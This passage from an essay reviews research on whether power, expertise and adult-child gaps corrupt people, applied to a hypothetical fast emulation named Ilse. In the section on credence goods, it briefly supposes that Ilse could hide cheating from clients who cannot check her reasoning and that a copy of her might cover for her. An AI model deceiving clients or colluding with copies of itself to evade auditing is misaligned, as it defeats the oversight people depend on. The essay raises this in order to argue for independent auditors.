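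Khademi and colleagues expected power to have a larger effect in the conditions where more people guessed the hypothesis, but the differences between conditions were not significant, so their study doesn't prove that demand effects produced the earlier findings. It shows more clearly that people can change how they describe themselves without changing their choices.

The result also suggests that a brief feeling of power is not always enough to change how people behave. In a preliminary test with 606 people, those who recalled having power rated their feeling of power at 5.08 out of 7, against 2.97 for those who recalled lacking it. Allocators averaged 5.24 and observers 2.56. Both methods therefore produced a strong feeling of power, but neither made people bolder with money.

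Giving people real control did no better, but they controlled very little. Each ticket had a one-in-ten chance of winning a dollar, so an allocator controlled an expected total of 50 cents. By contrast, in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment, leaders with more power more often enriched themselves at their followers' expense. Perhaps power affects how people treat those they control without making them reckless in unrelated matters. If so, Ilse might underpay her assistants after a promotion but be no more likely to gamble with the company's money.

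### Whether recall fails only when it is difficult

Supporters of the recall method have an explanation for some of its failures. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, proposed that recalling power works only if the memory comes easily. Someone who struggles to think of a time when they had power may conclude that they don't usually have much, so the task could leave them feeling weaker.

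They tested this in four online experiments. In the first three, participants recalled having or lacking power, answered one or two questions about confidence or conduct, and then rated how easy it had been to retrieve the memory.

- *Confidence* (97 people). Among those who found recall especially easy, recalling power raised confidence by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale. Among those who found it hardest, it made no difference.
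- *Disobedience* (146 people). Participants imagined that their landlord wanted them out as soon as possible and chose how long to take, on a ten-point scale. Recalling power increased the delay by 1.65 points when recall was especially easy, and tended to shorten it when recall was hard.
- *Rule breaking* (100 people). Recalling power made speeding to an appointment seem more acceptable, by 1.34 points out of seven, when recall was especially easy. It tended to have the opposite effect when recall was hard.

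People who often hold power may find such memories easier to retrieve, so ease of recall could simply reflect how often they hold power. The fourth experiment therefore varied ease directly by asking 202 people to recall either two experiences or eight. Lammers and colleagues report that ease again changed the effect of power on confidence.

This defence is reasonable and makes a testable prediction, but it also suggests that the method will often fail. In the experiments on disobedience and rule breaking, recalling power had no significant effect on people who found remembering about as easy as the average participant did, even though the average ratings were above 5 on a seven-point scale where 7 meant "very easy". The experiments also used self-reports and imagined situations, which are the kinds of measure most open to demand effects.

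Psychologists have lacked a good measure of what these methods do to people, which is part of the difficulty. *Redefining power in social psychology*, the introduction to a collection of papers, describes a new questionnaire, the Episodic Empowerment Scale, meant to fill this gap. It measures the experience of gaining or losing power, not a person's usual sense of power. An emulation that had held the same post for 50 subjective years might have little of that experience left, however much power it had.

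### Whether power makes people worse

Boldness can be harmless or even admirable, so evidence that power corrupts must show that it makes people treat others worse. The classic source is an experiment the psychologist David Kipnis published in 1972. MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"*, describes the experiment, in which 28 business students supervised a worker on a simulated task. Half of them could grant raises, deduct pay or transfer the worker elsewhere, while the other half could only use persuasion.

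The supervisors with these powers relied on persuasion in 32 of their 198 attempts to influence workers. They rated their workers' performance lower than the other supervisors did, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the less they thought the worker was worth. In this group, 35 per cent wanted to meet their workers for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79 per cent of the other supervisors. With 14 supervisors in each group, those percentages represent about 5 and 11 people.

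Kipnis also asked the supervisors why their workers had made an effort. Supervisors without special powers were almost three times as likely to credit the worker's own motivation, while those with powers more often pointed to external causes such as pay. This suggests how control could lower a person's opinion of others without making that person greedy or cruel. A supervisor who has just offered a raise has some reason to credit the raise for the hard work. After enough raises and deductions, the supervisor may find it hard to believe that the worker would do anything unprompted.

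That explanation applies only to supervisors who control rewards and punishments and use that control. If Ilse got her way only by out-arguing people, she would be more like the supervisors who had to persuade their workers, and who thought better of them. So if Kipnis was right, the experiment supports the view that the effects of power depend on control, and gives little reason to think that ability alone makes people contemptuous.

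But the experiment was very small, and four decades later MacLellan could not find a direct replication. Nine specialists MacLellan consulted didn't know of one. MacLellan then ran a pilot study with business and international development students. Supervisors used institutional powers in only 1 of 16 attempts when they had been told about them, and in 1 of 12 when they had not. Their ratings of the workers showed no obvious difference. Management norms may have changed since 1972, as MacLellan suggests, but 28 attempts are too few to confirm or refute Kipnis.

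A larger body of evidence concerns prosocial behaviour, such as helping, donating and cooperating. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, combined 106 effects from experiments that gave people power or made them feel powerful. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, which is nearly the same as *d*, and negative values mean power made people less helpful.

| | Average effect | Number of effects |
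|---|---|---|
| Assigned to a position with more or less power | −0.10 | 29 |
| Recalled or imagined power | −0.03 | 66 |
| Others could see the behaviour | +0.75 | 10 |
| Others could not see it | −0.37 | 13 |
| Request appealed to self-interest | +0.72 | 11 |
| Request appealed to concern for others | −0.07 | 6 |

Only the two positive effects are statistically significant. Neither assigning people positions of power nor having them recall a time they had power made them reliably less helpful, and the two methods gave similar results. Published and unpublished experiments did not differ significantly either (−0.03 against −0.16), so publication bias probably isn't hiding a strong effect.

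Zhu and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies around the average with a standard deviation of nearly 0.7 between experiments, so power could make people much kinder in one setting and much less kind in another. The effect seems to depend partly on whether anyone is watching. Powerful people may help in public to protect their reputation, and an emulation that runs for six subjective weeks between checks would have fewer occasions to do so. But the comparison between seen and unseen behaviour rests on 23 effects, and the negative figure for unseen behaviour could be due to chance.

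In more than a dozen of the individual results, the reported effect is negative but its confidence interval, the range of plausible values around it, is entirely positive. Zhu and colleagues may have reversed the sign of the effect, but not of the interval, for measures on which a high score meant unhelpful behaviour. If some of the reversals were mistakes, the true averages would be more favourable to power than those in the table.

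Reputation can't explain every case of generosity among the powerful. *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status* (2025) covers only helpful acts that don't raise the helper's own status, and reports that power promotes them more than status does. This counts against trying to keep a fast emulation decent by giving it esteem but no control. In Hanson's imagined economy, speed brings status more surely than it brings power. An emulation that everyone admired but nobody depended on might be less generous than one with real responsibilities, which is close to what Tost would predict.

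### Power as an amplifier

Sabey explains these mixed results by saying that power strengthens whatever tendencies people already have. The W. P. Carey School of Business quotes Sabey as comparing power to caffeine, and reports that power is linked to helping and speaking up as well as to aggression, risky decisions and sexual harassment. The practical advice is to choose powerholders carefully or train them well. If power affects emulations the same way, the choice of whom to scan would matter even more for powerful posts than for minor ones.

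An experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh, which MacLellan also describes, fits this idea. Students divided work between themselves and people who were absent. Those who tended to view relationships as exchanges gave more work to the others, while those who cared more about other people's needs took more themselves.

If power only amplified character, it would make considerate people more considerate and selfish people more selfish. If it corrupted everyone, both groups would become more selfish. Studies have linked power sometimes to kindness and sometimes to aggression, but they differ in their situations as well as their participants, so these mixed findings don't show which possibility is right. In the experiment by Bendahan and colleagues, honesty did not protect leaders from the effect of power, which is a counterexample to pure amplification. Choosing carefully whom to emulate is therefore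 a sensible precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that power won't corrupt the emulation.

### What an argument about emulations can assume

An argument by analogy can safely be based on the finding that people with more power tend to feel better and act more readily, though the average effect is modest. It can't be based on the claim that power generally makes people cruel or selfish, or that a few minutes of feeling powerful will change what people do when they have something to lose.

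These limits apply to reassuring arguments too. An allocator who controls five lottery tickets for a few minutes is a poor model for an emulation that spends a subjective century in charge of a company. Power on that scale could have effects that no online experiment would detect. Studies of people who have held high office for decades come closer, but those people may have differed from others before they took office. Nobody has evidence about a person who thinks 1,000 times faster than everyone else, and an enormous gap between the parties is not enough reason to infer a large correlation from the modest one found among ordinary people.

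## What experts and novices show

Some people know far more than those around them but have no authority. A hospital pharmacist, for example, may understand drugs much better than the administrator who decides whether to renew her contract. If great ability alone produced the effects of power, experts like her should show them. Psychologists have rarely tested this directly, but they have studied people who feel like experts, people in power who feel incompetent, and sellers who know much more than their customers.

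### Feeling like an expert

Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) proposed in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition* that social norms entitle experts to be dogmatic, so people who see themselves as experts should become less willing to consider other views. The researchers called this the earned dogmatism effect and reported six experiments supporting it. The journalist Olivia Goldhill puts the total number of participants at 272.

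In one experiment, 50 people recruited online took a general knowledge test. Some had easy questions, such as which country gave the United States the Statue of Liberty, and others had hard ones, such as Chopin's nationality. Everyone then rated their agreement with statements like "I have no patience for arguments I disagree with". According to Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*, people who took the easy test answered more questions correctly and described themselves as less open-minded.

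The Psychologist's *Digest, December 2015* (2015) describes a similar method for politics. Some participants had to name the current president and others Nixon's first vice-president, and the experimenters' feedback reinforced their feelings of knowledge or ignorance. Those who felt more expert reported being less open to other political views.

These experiments are too small to show how large the effect is. As in the small studies of recalled power, a statistically significant effect in groups of about 25 people will look fairly large even if the true effect is small.

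The effect may also come from failure rather than success. In an online Q&A, *Science AMA Series* (Open-Minded_Experts, 2015), Erika Price, one of the researchers, said the effect could equally be called "humbled ignorance". Perhaps the easy test did nothing, and the hard test reminded people how little they knew. An experiment with only an easy and a hard test can't separate these explanations. If failure opens minds, a very capable emulation risks being closed-minded because it seldom fails at anything people ask of it.

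A reader also asked why the researchers had not measured behaviour. Price replied that their questionnaire was quick and predicted related outcomes, such as warmth towards minority groups, while behaviour was much harder to measure online. But people's descriptions of themselves can change without their behaviour changing, as happened with risk taking in the experiment by Khademi and colleagues.

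### The expert's role

Other experiments tested what people think experts are entitled to do. In one, 34 people read about Jason, who has lost patience with political opinions he disagrees with. Half read that he was an expert in politics and half that he knew very little about it. Business Insider reports that people found his attitude more acceptable if he was an expert. In another experiment, participants imagined a party where someone, either "you" or "John", ignored the other guests' political opinions. In both versions, participants thought this was more justified if that person knew more than the other guests.

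The Psychologist concludes from the party experiment that a sense of power can't explain earned dogmatism, because people excused John too, and his expertise gave them no reason to feel special. This is good evidence that people believe experts have a licence to be dogmatic, but weaker evidence about why people who did well on the tests became less open-minded, since they may have felt powerful as well as entitled.

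Price explained the licence by saying experts have usually heard the counter-arguments before and are more likely to be right. She and her colleagues don't think closed-mindedness is always bad. If Ilse spends six subjective weeks examining objections to a tax scheme while her manager is at lunch, she has some excuse for being impatient with the first objection he thinks of. Her impatience would not be corruption, although it would make her harder to correct when she is wrong.

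In 2018 the psychologist Robert Calin-Jageman published direct replications of these experiments. The effect appeared again when people took the role of an expert or a novice, but not when they succeeded or failed at a test. Ottati and colleagues replied with further demonstrations, using methods they considered better suited to producing the effect. Their reply is fair, because a weak method can miss a real effect. But if feeling capable makes people dogmatic only under carefully chosen conditions, we can't assume it will do so in an emulation.

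The replications suggest that being in the position of an expert matters more than feeling able. Even the result for roles may only reflect beliefs about how experts are allowed to behave, since participants were told to imagine being the expert in the room and then answered questions about listening to others.

Actual knowledge doesn't have a consistent effect either. In *Political Expertise and Open-Minded Cognition* (2018), Ottati and colleagues describe the evidence on politically knowledgeable people as mixed. In some studies they are better at correcting for bias. In others they are better at defending what they already believe, and more likely to remember information about a candidate in a way that fits the candidate's party. Becoming an expert also involves being wrong many times, which a five-minute quiz doesn't reproduce.

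Feeling able or ignorant may still affect people in other ways. *The Psychologist* reports that people who had just taken an easy quiz on American geography were more likely to claim knowledge they didn't have. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert (economist) opinion* (Meyers, Turpin and colleagues, 2020) reports that people became more willing to accept economists' views when they felt ignorant. Both results concern how far people trust their own knowledge, and neither shows that feeling able makes people want to control others or treat them badly.

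An expert's role also requires other people. Ilse acquires hers when the company introduces her as its authority on tax and her colleagues start deferring to her, and she would acquire it the same way if she thought at human speed. Price thought that changing the norm within a field might weaken the effect, so an employer might tell fast advisers, and everyone who consults them, that answering objections is part of the role.

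### Powerful people who feel incompetent

In four studies, Fast and Chen (2009), in *When the Boss Feels Inadequate*, found that power was associated with greater aggression only among people who felt incompetent in the area where they had power. If ability worked like power, adding it to real power should make people behave worse, which is the opposite of what they found.

- *Study 1* measured how much power people had at work.
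- *Study 2* manipulated power by having people recall a role.
- *Study 3* assigned power in the laboratory. Some participants also received a boost to their sense of self-worth, and among them the aggression disappeared.
- *Study 4* returned to power in the workplace, and boosting self-worth again removed the aggression.

Fast and Chen conclude that powerful people who feel inadequate become aggressive because their self-image is under threat. A boss is supposed to be competent, so a boss who feels incompetent has more to be defensive about than a clerk who feels the same way. The boosts to self-worth support this explanation, because they removed the aggression without taking away anyone's power.

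The four studies use different methods, which is a strength, but their results may be too consistent. If each of four experiments has a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, all four will succeed only about 13 per cent of the time. When an article reports only successes despite such odds, readers may suspect that the researchers left out failures or adjusted their analyses.

Francis (2014), in *The frequency of excess success for articles in Psychological Science*, applied a test based on this reasoning to articles the journal published between 2009 and 2012, and found problems in 36 of 44. Van Boxtel and Koch (2016), in *Reevaluating excess success in psychological science*, objected that the result depends on which experiments and tests one includes, and that Francis had wrongly flagged one of their articles. Fast and Chen's article appeared in *Psychological Science* in 2009,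 which is a reason to want a large independent replication before relying on its findings, though it doesn't make them false.

If the findings are right, a powerful emulation that is securely better at its job than anyone else should be less aggressive than an insecure human boss. This counts against the argument that superiority corrupts, at least for aggression. The emulation might still be inconsiderate, since people can neglect or look down on others without wanting to hurt them.

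Speed also may not make an emulation secure. Fast and Chen's condition is competence in the area where a person has power. Suppose the company promotes Ilse from tax work to running a department. She may be the best tax lawyer in the world and still not know why her staff keep resigning. Thinking faster gives her more time to worry between conversations, but it doesn't increase the number of conversations she can have. Her confidence could also collapse if the company installed an emulation ten times faster than she is. The same could happen if her staff obeyed her but regarded her as equipment, which would give her power with little status.

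This makes it harder to keep a powerful emulation humble. The research on earned dogmatism suggests reminding it of what it doesn't know, while Fast and Chen's suggests that making it feel incompetent could be dangerous. Price gave similar advice about persuading people who overrate their knowledge. She recommended subtly drawing attention to its limits, because people may become defensive and stop listening if their self-image is badly threatened.

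### Sellers who know more than their customers

When a mechanic says the brakes need replacing, the driver usually can't tell whether this is true, and may not be able to tell afterwards whether the mechanic replaced them. Economists call such goods and services credence goods. Kerschbamer and Sutter explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* that the buyer can't verify the seller's recommendation and has to rely on the seller's honesty. These markets show what people do with superior knowledge when money is at stake.

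In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?* (2011), Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues sent three men in their late twenties on 174 taxi rides in Athens. The men left the same starting point for the same destination a minute or two apart and recorded their routes with hidden GPS trackers. One gave the destination in Greek. Another also spoke Greek but added that he didn't know the city. The third said both things in English, which suggested that he didn't know the Greek fare rules either.

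The researchers later extended the experiment to 348 rides. Balafoutas (2013), in *Don’t get taken for a ride*, gives these results:

| Passenger | Detours | Charged too much for the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Hardly any | About 5% |
| Greek from elsewhere | About twice as long as a local's | About 5% |
| Foreigner | About twice as long as a local's | About 20% |

Most drivers were honest with everyone, but the cheating that did occur closely matched what each passenger seemed not to know. Greeks from out of town didn't know the route, so some drivers took them on detours, but these drivers charged the right fare for the distance because the fare rules are the same all over Greece.

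The drivers who carried locals presumably knew Athens as well as those who carried foreigners, so the pattern depended on what the passengers knew rather than on differences in the drivers' expertise. But this doesn't show that an advantage in knowledge changes anybody's character. A driver willing to cheat anyone would still cheat only foreigners if only they failed to notice. The experiment shows how often drivers took an opportunity to cheat, but it gives no evidence that years of knowing the streets had made them less honest.

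The taxi evidence also can't separate the effect of superior knowledge from the effect of control. A passenger who doesn't know the way knows less than the driver and, while sitting in the taxi, has nowhere else to get the information. In Emerson's terms, this makes the passenger more dependent on the driver. Balafoutas suggests checking the route on a phone, which would reduce the passenger's dependence without making the driver any less expert. If drivers cheated such passengers less, that would suggest that the drivers' expertise was not the cause of the cheating.

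Studies of other trades come closer to holding the seller's knowledge constant. A repair shop understands computers equally well whether or not the customer has insurance. The University of Cologne's *Expensive services for insured customers* reports that Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter found that computer repairs cost 80 per cent more when the shop knew an insurer would pay. Insurance gives the customer less reason to object to the bill, but it doesn't make the customer more ignorant or more in need of a working computer.

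The evidence on whether competition reduces cheating is mixed. If customers' dependence on a seller causes cheating, there should be less of it where they can easily go elsewhere. Rasch and Waibel found this in the German car repair market, where more competition reduced the incentive of corporate garages to charge for work they hadn't done. But Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2020), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, found no such effect among dentists. They sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and 28 per cent recommended some. The number of dentists in the area had no significant effect on the result.

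Gottschalk and colleagues used the wait for the next appointment to estimate dentists' spare capacity, and found that dentists with shorter waits recommended unnecessary treatment more often. This result is hard to attribute to power as Emerson defines it. A dentist with few appointments needs each patient more than a busy dentist does, and so has less power over that patient, other things being equal. The most likely explanation is that dentists with spare time have more to gain from extra work.

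Misconduct in these markets seems to depend less on how much the expert knows than on whether the customer can check the work, whether anyone will object, and whether the expert will profit. Some apparent misconduct may also have an innocent explanation. Balafoutas and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Surgeons may be exploiting patients who know less, but physicians may also be warier of surgery. The researchers preferred to study taxis because a mechanic who replaces a sound part may be cautious or incompetent rather than dishonest.

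Profit matters especially for Ilse. Athens taxi drivers who lease their cars pay a fixed amount for each shift and keep all the fares, including whatever they gain by cheating. Balafoutas and colleagues contrast them with mechanics and doctors on fixed wages, who have less to gain. If the company rents Ilse out to clients and keeps the fees, she is like a salaried mechanic, and her owner has the financial reason to cheat. Paying her a commission would give her that reason too.

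Ilse's speed would make cheating easier to hide, because no human client could check six weeks of reasoning for every hour on the bill. A second copy of her could check it at the same speed, but if Ilse were willing to deceive clients, the copy might be willing to cover for her. An emulation of a different tax lawyer would be a better auditor.

### Forgetting what other people don't know

Experts can also seem inconsiderate without having power or wanting to gain anything. People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it. The economists Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber called this the curse of knowledge in a 1989 article. In their experiments, people who had seen companies' actual earnings tried to predict the forecasts of people who had not. They couldn't fully ignore what they knew, although ignoring it would have earned them more money. Trading in a market reduced the error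 by about half.

The psychologist Elizabeth Newton demonstrated this more simply in a 1990 doctoral thesis. She asked people to tap out the rhythms of well-known songs on a table and predict how often a listener would recognise them. The tappers expected listeners to name about half the songs, but the listeners named 3 out of 120. A tapper hears the tune in her head along with the taps, which makes it hard for her to hear the taps as the listener does.

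To an observer, this looks much like the inattention that psychologists attribute to power. A powerful person and an expert may both give instructions that nobody can follow, and may both be annoyed by questions. But the tappers had no control over the listeners and no reason to want them to fail. So a manager who receives a baffling memo from Ilse can't conclude that she has become arrogant.

The remedies also differ. A boss who doesn't bother to consider other people may need an incentive, such as a complaint procedure. An expert who is already trying to consider them needs better information about what they know. Knowledgeable people can use such information when they get it. Balafoutas and colleagues describe a 1968 experiment in which a researcher named Kingsbury asked pedestrians in Boston for directions to a department store. When he used a rural Missouri dialect instead of the local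 one, they gave significantly longer and more detailed directions.

Speed could directly strengthen the curse of knowledge. Suppose Ilse sends her manager a memo at five in the afternoon and he replies with a question at nine the next morning. If she has worked on the problem all night, she has spent nearly two more subjective years on it, and ideas that were new to her when she wrote the memo may now seem too obvious to mention. She has become worse at explaining things to him, though she has gained no control over him and need not feel powerful.

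If she has spent those two years on something else, she may have the opposite problem and barely remember the memo. In either case, the company could restart the copy of her it saved at five o'clock and have it answer the question. The copy would still know far more about tax than the manager does, but no more than Ilse did when she wrote to him.

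## What adults and children show

Experts often know far more than other people without having any say over those people's lives. Parents of small children usually have both greater ability and control. A father can plan a week ahead, react faster than his three-year-old daughter and foresee that scissors could cut her. He also decides when she eats, sleeps and goes outside. Most people never have a greater advantage in ability over another person than they have over a small child, so child-rearing is an obvious place to look for the effects of such an advantage.

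Parents nearly always have both greater ability than their children and authority over them. When a father takes scissors away from his child, he uses his knowledge, his strength and his right to decide, and we can't tell from his conduct alone which of these affects his character. Delia Porta, in *Identifying Mothers' and Children's Use and Perceptions of Power in their Relationship*, studied 41 children and found that their mothers used more coercive power than the children did, as well as more information power, which comes from having knowledge to offer. If parents are mostly kind, either their ability or their authority could be the reason, and the same is true if some are cruel.

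But parents with similar advantages can feel very differently about them. The psychologist Daphne Bugental and her colleagues spent decades studying adults who feel that the child has more power than they do.

### Measuring power over a child

Bugental's group measured this feeling with the Parent Attribution Test. According to *The Baby Care Questionnaire*, participants imagine that they looked after a neighbour's child for an afternoon and that it went badly. They then rate, from 1 to 7, how important various causes would have been. Some causes are within the adult's control, such as the approach the adult used, and others are not, such as illness. The child's causes are divided the same way, with stubbornness counting as controllable and tiredness as uncontrollable.

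Suppose a mother gives the adult's controllable causes an average of 3 and the uncontrollable ones 5. For the child, she gives 6 and 3. The scoring reverses the ratings of uncontrollable causes by subtracting them from 8:

- adult's control = (3 + (8 − 5)) / 2 = 3
- child's control = (6 + (8 − 3)) / 2 = 5.5
- perceived control = 3 − 5.5 = −2.5

Her negative score means she sees the child as having more control over the bad afternoon than she would have had. Psychologists describe such people as having low perceived power, though the test measures only who they think determines a failure. The Sense of Power scale is broader and measures whether they think they usually get their way.

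The test has no questions about how powerful people feel, so they probably find it hard to guess what the researchers expect. But it is not very precise. Bugental, Ellerson and colleagues (2002), in *A Cognitive Approach to Child Abuse Prevention*, report that people's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.63. In their own sample, answers within each group of causes were only moderately consistent.

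### Teaching a difficult child

Bugental and Lewis (1999), in *The Paradoxical Misuse of Power by Those Who See Themselves as Powerless*, asked women with high or low perceived power to teach a computer game to a child who was either responsive or unresponsive. The women with low perceived power were more preoccupied with control before the lesson and spoke less fluently during it. Bugental and Lewis concluded that such reactions create the conditions for misunderstanding and conflict. A child who can't follow halting instructions may well stop listening, which would seem to confirm the woman's fear that she has no influence.

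A master's thesis, Hu (2007), in *Mothers' Perceptions of Power and the Use of Psychological Control*, describes several related experiments by Bugental's group:

- In 1993, mothers with low perceived control taught the computer game with a faster heartbeat and a stronger skin response, a sign of arousal. They also reported more negative thoughts, particularly when the child seemed unresponsive.
- In 1990, women with low perceived power showed more sadness and annoyance towards difficult children than towards easy ones, whether or not the child was their own. With an unrelated difficult child, they became more annoyed as they got to know the child.
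- In 1999, women who had an ambiguous degree of control over a child's training used more punitive force in their negative feedback if their perceived power was low.
- In 2000, parents judged whether they or their child better fitted words such as "bossy", which was meant to remind them of the balance of power. Fathers with low perceived power then criticised their child more and gave lower ratings to the child's drawings and mazes. Mothers did not.

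The experiment with fathers used priming, and independent replications of priming studies have often failed, which is a reason to distrust it. The other experiments rely on existing differences in the women's perceived power, and women with low perceived power may also differ in anxiety, mood or experience with children.

All these adults knew and could do far more than the children, yet some parents evidently felt weaker than a child, and some even felt threatened by infants. This is a serious problem for the idea that Ilse would feel powerful merely because she is far more capable than everyone else. People seem to judge their power partly by whether others respond to them, and a parent's greater ability to plan doesn't make a baby stop crying.

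### Harsh parenting and abuse

Bugental and colleagues report that physically abusive parents are more likely than other parents to see the child as powerful and themselves as lacking power. Such parents often describe themselves as victims, and some believe that infants misbehave on purpose. Women who felt powerless before their child was born were also more likely to maltreat the child later, so a difficult baby can't have caused that earlier feeling.

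Difficult children can lower a parent's confidence, though. *Parental Reactivity to Disruptive Behavior in Toddlerhood* describes an experiment in which a challenging situation with a toddler made parents feel less effective and more stressed. The link between feeling powerless and being harsh among parents of older children could therefore arise partly because difficult behaviour makes parents feel powerless.

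The mother's history could also explain part of the link. *Little tyrants or just plain tired* followed 88 at-risk women from late in their first pregnancy until 18 months after the birth. Stress and past trauma were associated with believing that children had more control over problems and that the mother herself had less. Trauma might also make people harsh for reasons other than these beliefs.

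Hu's own study is a further reason for caution. Among 257 mothers of children aged three to four, those with low perceived power reported more psychological control, such as making a child feel guilty or withdrawing affection, both at the start and two years later. But low perceived power did not predict an increase once Hu accounted for how much psychological control each mother had used at the start.

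Bugental and colleagues ran a randomised trial, with 96 families at moderate risk of abuse, to test whether changing mothers' beliefs would change their behaviour. One group received only information about local services. A second group also had home visits for a year, with advice on child development, social support and managing anger. A third group had the same visits, but each was meant to begin with a short exercise in which the visitor asked about a recent problem and what might have caused it. If the mother answered that the baby was angry with her, or that she was a bad mother, the visitor kept asking until she thought of a cause that was nobody's fault, such as the baby's formula. The mother then chose something to try, and they discussed the result at the next visit.

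| | Physically abused the baby in the first year | Approximate number of mothers |
|---|---|---|
| Information only | 26% | 5 of 19 |
| Ordinary visits | 23% | 6 of 26 |
| Visits with the exercise | 4% | 1 of 28 |

The most common kinds of abuse were shaking the baby and hitting, or trying to hit, the baby with an object. The difference is large, but it depends on 12 abusive mothers among the 73 who finished the programme. The mothers also reported the abuse themselves, after the researchers had told them that the law required visitors to report it.

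The exercise raised perceived power. Mothers who had done it gave more weight to causes they could control, and they drew their child with a smaller head, which the researchers took as a sign that the child seemed less powerful. But this change in perceived power did not significantly account for the drop in harshness, which a fall in depression explained somewhat better. The trial is good evidence that explaining problems differently can make parents gentler, but weaker evidence that feeling more powerful makes them so.

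Bugental and Schwartz (2009), in *A Cognitive Approach to Child Mistreatment Prevention Among Medically At-Risk Infants*, repeated the comparison between the two kinds of visit with 102 mothers. Corporal punishment, such as spanking, was less common among mothers who did the exercise (21 per cent) than among those who did not (35 per cent). Abuse was too rare in both groups to compare (4 and 5 per cent), so the most striking result of the earlier trial has still not been replicated.

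### The paradox of powerless parents

Bugental and Lewis call it a paradox that people misuse power because they see themselves as powerless. The paradox disappears once we distinguish structural power from the sense of power. To a parent who feels powerless, ordinary crying seems like a challenge they are losing, which gives them a motive to misuse power. They still have real control over the baby, including the strength to shake it and the authority to be alone with it.

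Hu describes two older ideas about how the motive arises. Raven and Kruglanski proposed that people who feel weak become hostile, assume the other person is too, and strike because they expect retaliation. Fiske and colleagues emphasised anxiety. They proposed that people who feel they lack control watch others closely and think about them in simpler terms, which could make force look like an easy solution. The aggression of bosses who feel incompetent fits the same pattern.

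These findings do little to undermine the strict view that power effects require control over others. Abusive parents control their children, so they aren't an example of power effects without control. But gentle parents have the same control, so control can't explain the difference between them.

The view that feeling powerful is enough is harder to defend. If that feeling corrupted people, the parents who felt most powerful should treat their children worst, but Bugental's work suggests that many of the worst parents feel the least powerful. The feeling might still make people bold without making them cruel. A low sense of power might also affect people differently when they have real control. Approach-inhibition theory predicts that people who lack power will be vigilant and inhibited. The women in the teaching experiments were vigilant, but abusive parents show little inhibition.

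These experiments didn't measure how fast the adults' thoughts felt to them, so they can't show whether fast thinking makes people feel powerful. An emulation that gained authority over people through its speed might still feel unable to influence them, which the results suggest would be dangerous.

Suppose the company puts Ilse in charge of a human trainee, Ben, and lets her set his pay. If he hesitates for five seconds before answering a question, she waits 83 subjective minutes. Such silence seems to trouble adults with low perceived power because it can look like defiance to them. Ilse knows how slow Ben is compared with her, so she at least has an innocent explanation. But if he regularly ignores her advice, she may feel powerless despite her ability, and she can hurt him by cutting his pay. Bugental's exercise suggests asking Ilse what else might explain his behaviour before she decides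 what to do.

Feeling powerful may also lead people to harm others. Fradera (2016), in *New power in the hands of the chronically powerless can be toxic*, warns against blaming inappropriate behaviour on powerlessness alone, and notes that reminders of power have led some men to say they would be readier to coerce sex. Bugental and Shennum (2002), in *Gender, Power, and Violence in the Family*, studied 39 couples at risk of abusing their children. Women who had been abused as children saw themselves as having little power relative to a child, while men with that history tended to see themselves as very powerful.

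*Parental Attributions of Control for Child Behaviour* cites evidence that parents who hold themselves responsible for a child's bad behaviour are more likely to overreact and use physical aggression. A parent may think that a tantrum is her fault without knowing how to stop it. Telling Ilse that everything Ben does depends on her could therefore be a poor way to make her feel capable.

### Ability without authority

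To isolate the effect of superior ability, researchers would need to study adults who know much more than a child but have little control over the child. The experiments with strangers' children come closest. A woman who meets a child in a laboratory has nearly the same advantage in ability as the child's mother, but much less authority. Women with low perceived power reacted badly to difficult children, both their own and strangers', so the reaction doesn't require a parent's authority. But the researchers had put the women in charge of a task, so they still had some authority.

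Sims, Chin and colleagues (2001), in *Caregiver attributions are not just for children*, found that people who saw children as having more control than themselves felt worse during a short meeting with a puppy they perceived as difficult. In a second study, people who attributed a great deal of power to children felt worse with a young cat, however much power they attributed to themselves. A person's large advantage over a puppy did not guarantee good feelings towards it. Neither study measured cruelty, and the participants presumably also had some control over the animals.

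Studies of older siblings, babysitters and teachers would be more informative. A ten-year-old knows far more than her four-year-old brother, but their parents have authority over both of them. Some babysitters are allowed to send a child to bed early and others aren't. Nobody appears to have published a study that uses such differences to separate the effects of ability from those of authority, or an experiment comparing teachers who have the authority to discipline a class with equally able teachers who don't.

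In such an experiment, researchers could ask students to teach a game to children aged five or twelve, and randomly choose which students could give or withhold prizes. If superior ability made people contemptuous, even students without prizes should think less of the five-year-olds than of the twelve-year-olds, after allowing for how well the children played. If control caused the contempt, having prizes to give should affect students' opinions more than the age gap does. Kipnis varied control over rewards in a similar way, but planned no difference in ability between the supervisors and the workers they managed.

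### Whether superiority produces care

Most parents don't abuse their children, and many make great sacrifices for them. This suggests a hopeful argument that if people are kindest to those they surpass most, an emulation 1,000 times faster than everyone else might treat the rest of us as a good parent treats a baby.

Tost's idea that power can make people feel responsible gives some support to a modest version of this argument. But parents usually care about their children for other reasons, so a child's weakness may only bring out that concern. Having more power may also remove a reason for restraint. *Actor and Partner Power Are Distinct and Have Differential Effects* reports six studies of close relationships, with 1,787 participants in total, in which people with less power held back their feelings more, apparently to prevent bad outcomes they could not control.

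Bugental's first trial counts against the stronger version. Some of the babies had been born early or had slightly low scores on a health check at birth, and such babies tend to be less responsive. If greater weakness produced more care, their mothers should have been gentler. Among mothers who did not do the exercise, 58 per cent of the 12 with these babies treated them harshly, and their average harshness score was 0.42, compared with 0.17 for mothers of healthier babies. The group is small, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but there is no sign that a larger gap protected the baby.

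Parents' care has other sources, and a fast emulation would share only some of them. Kinship is the most obvious. Biologists explain help between relatives with Hamilton's rule, which holds that natural selection can favour helping when

*r* × *b* > *c*

*b* is how much the help increases the relative's reproduction, *c* is how much it reduces the helper's, and *r* is how closely the two are related, which is one half for a parent and child. The feelings that evolved this way respond to experiences such as giving birth and raising a child, which Ilse would remember. If she had a daughter before the scan, she would probably still love her. But these feelings give her no such reason to care about Ben.

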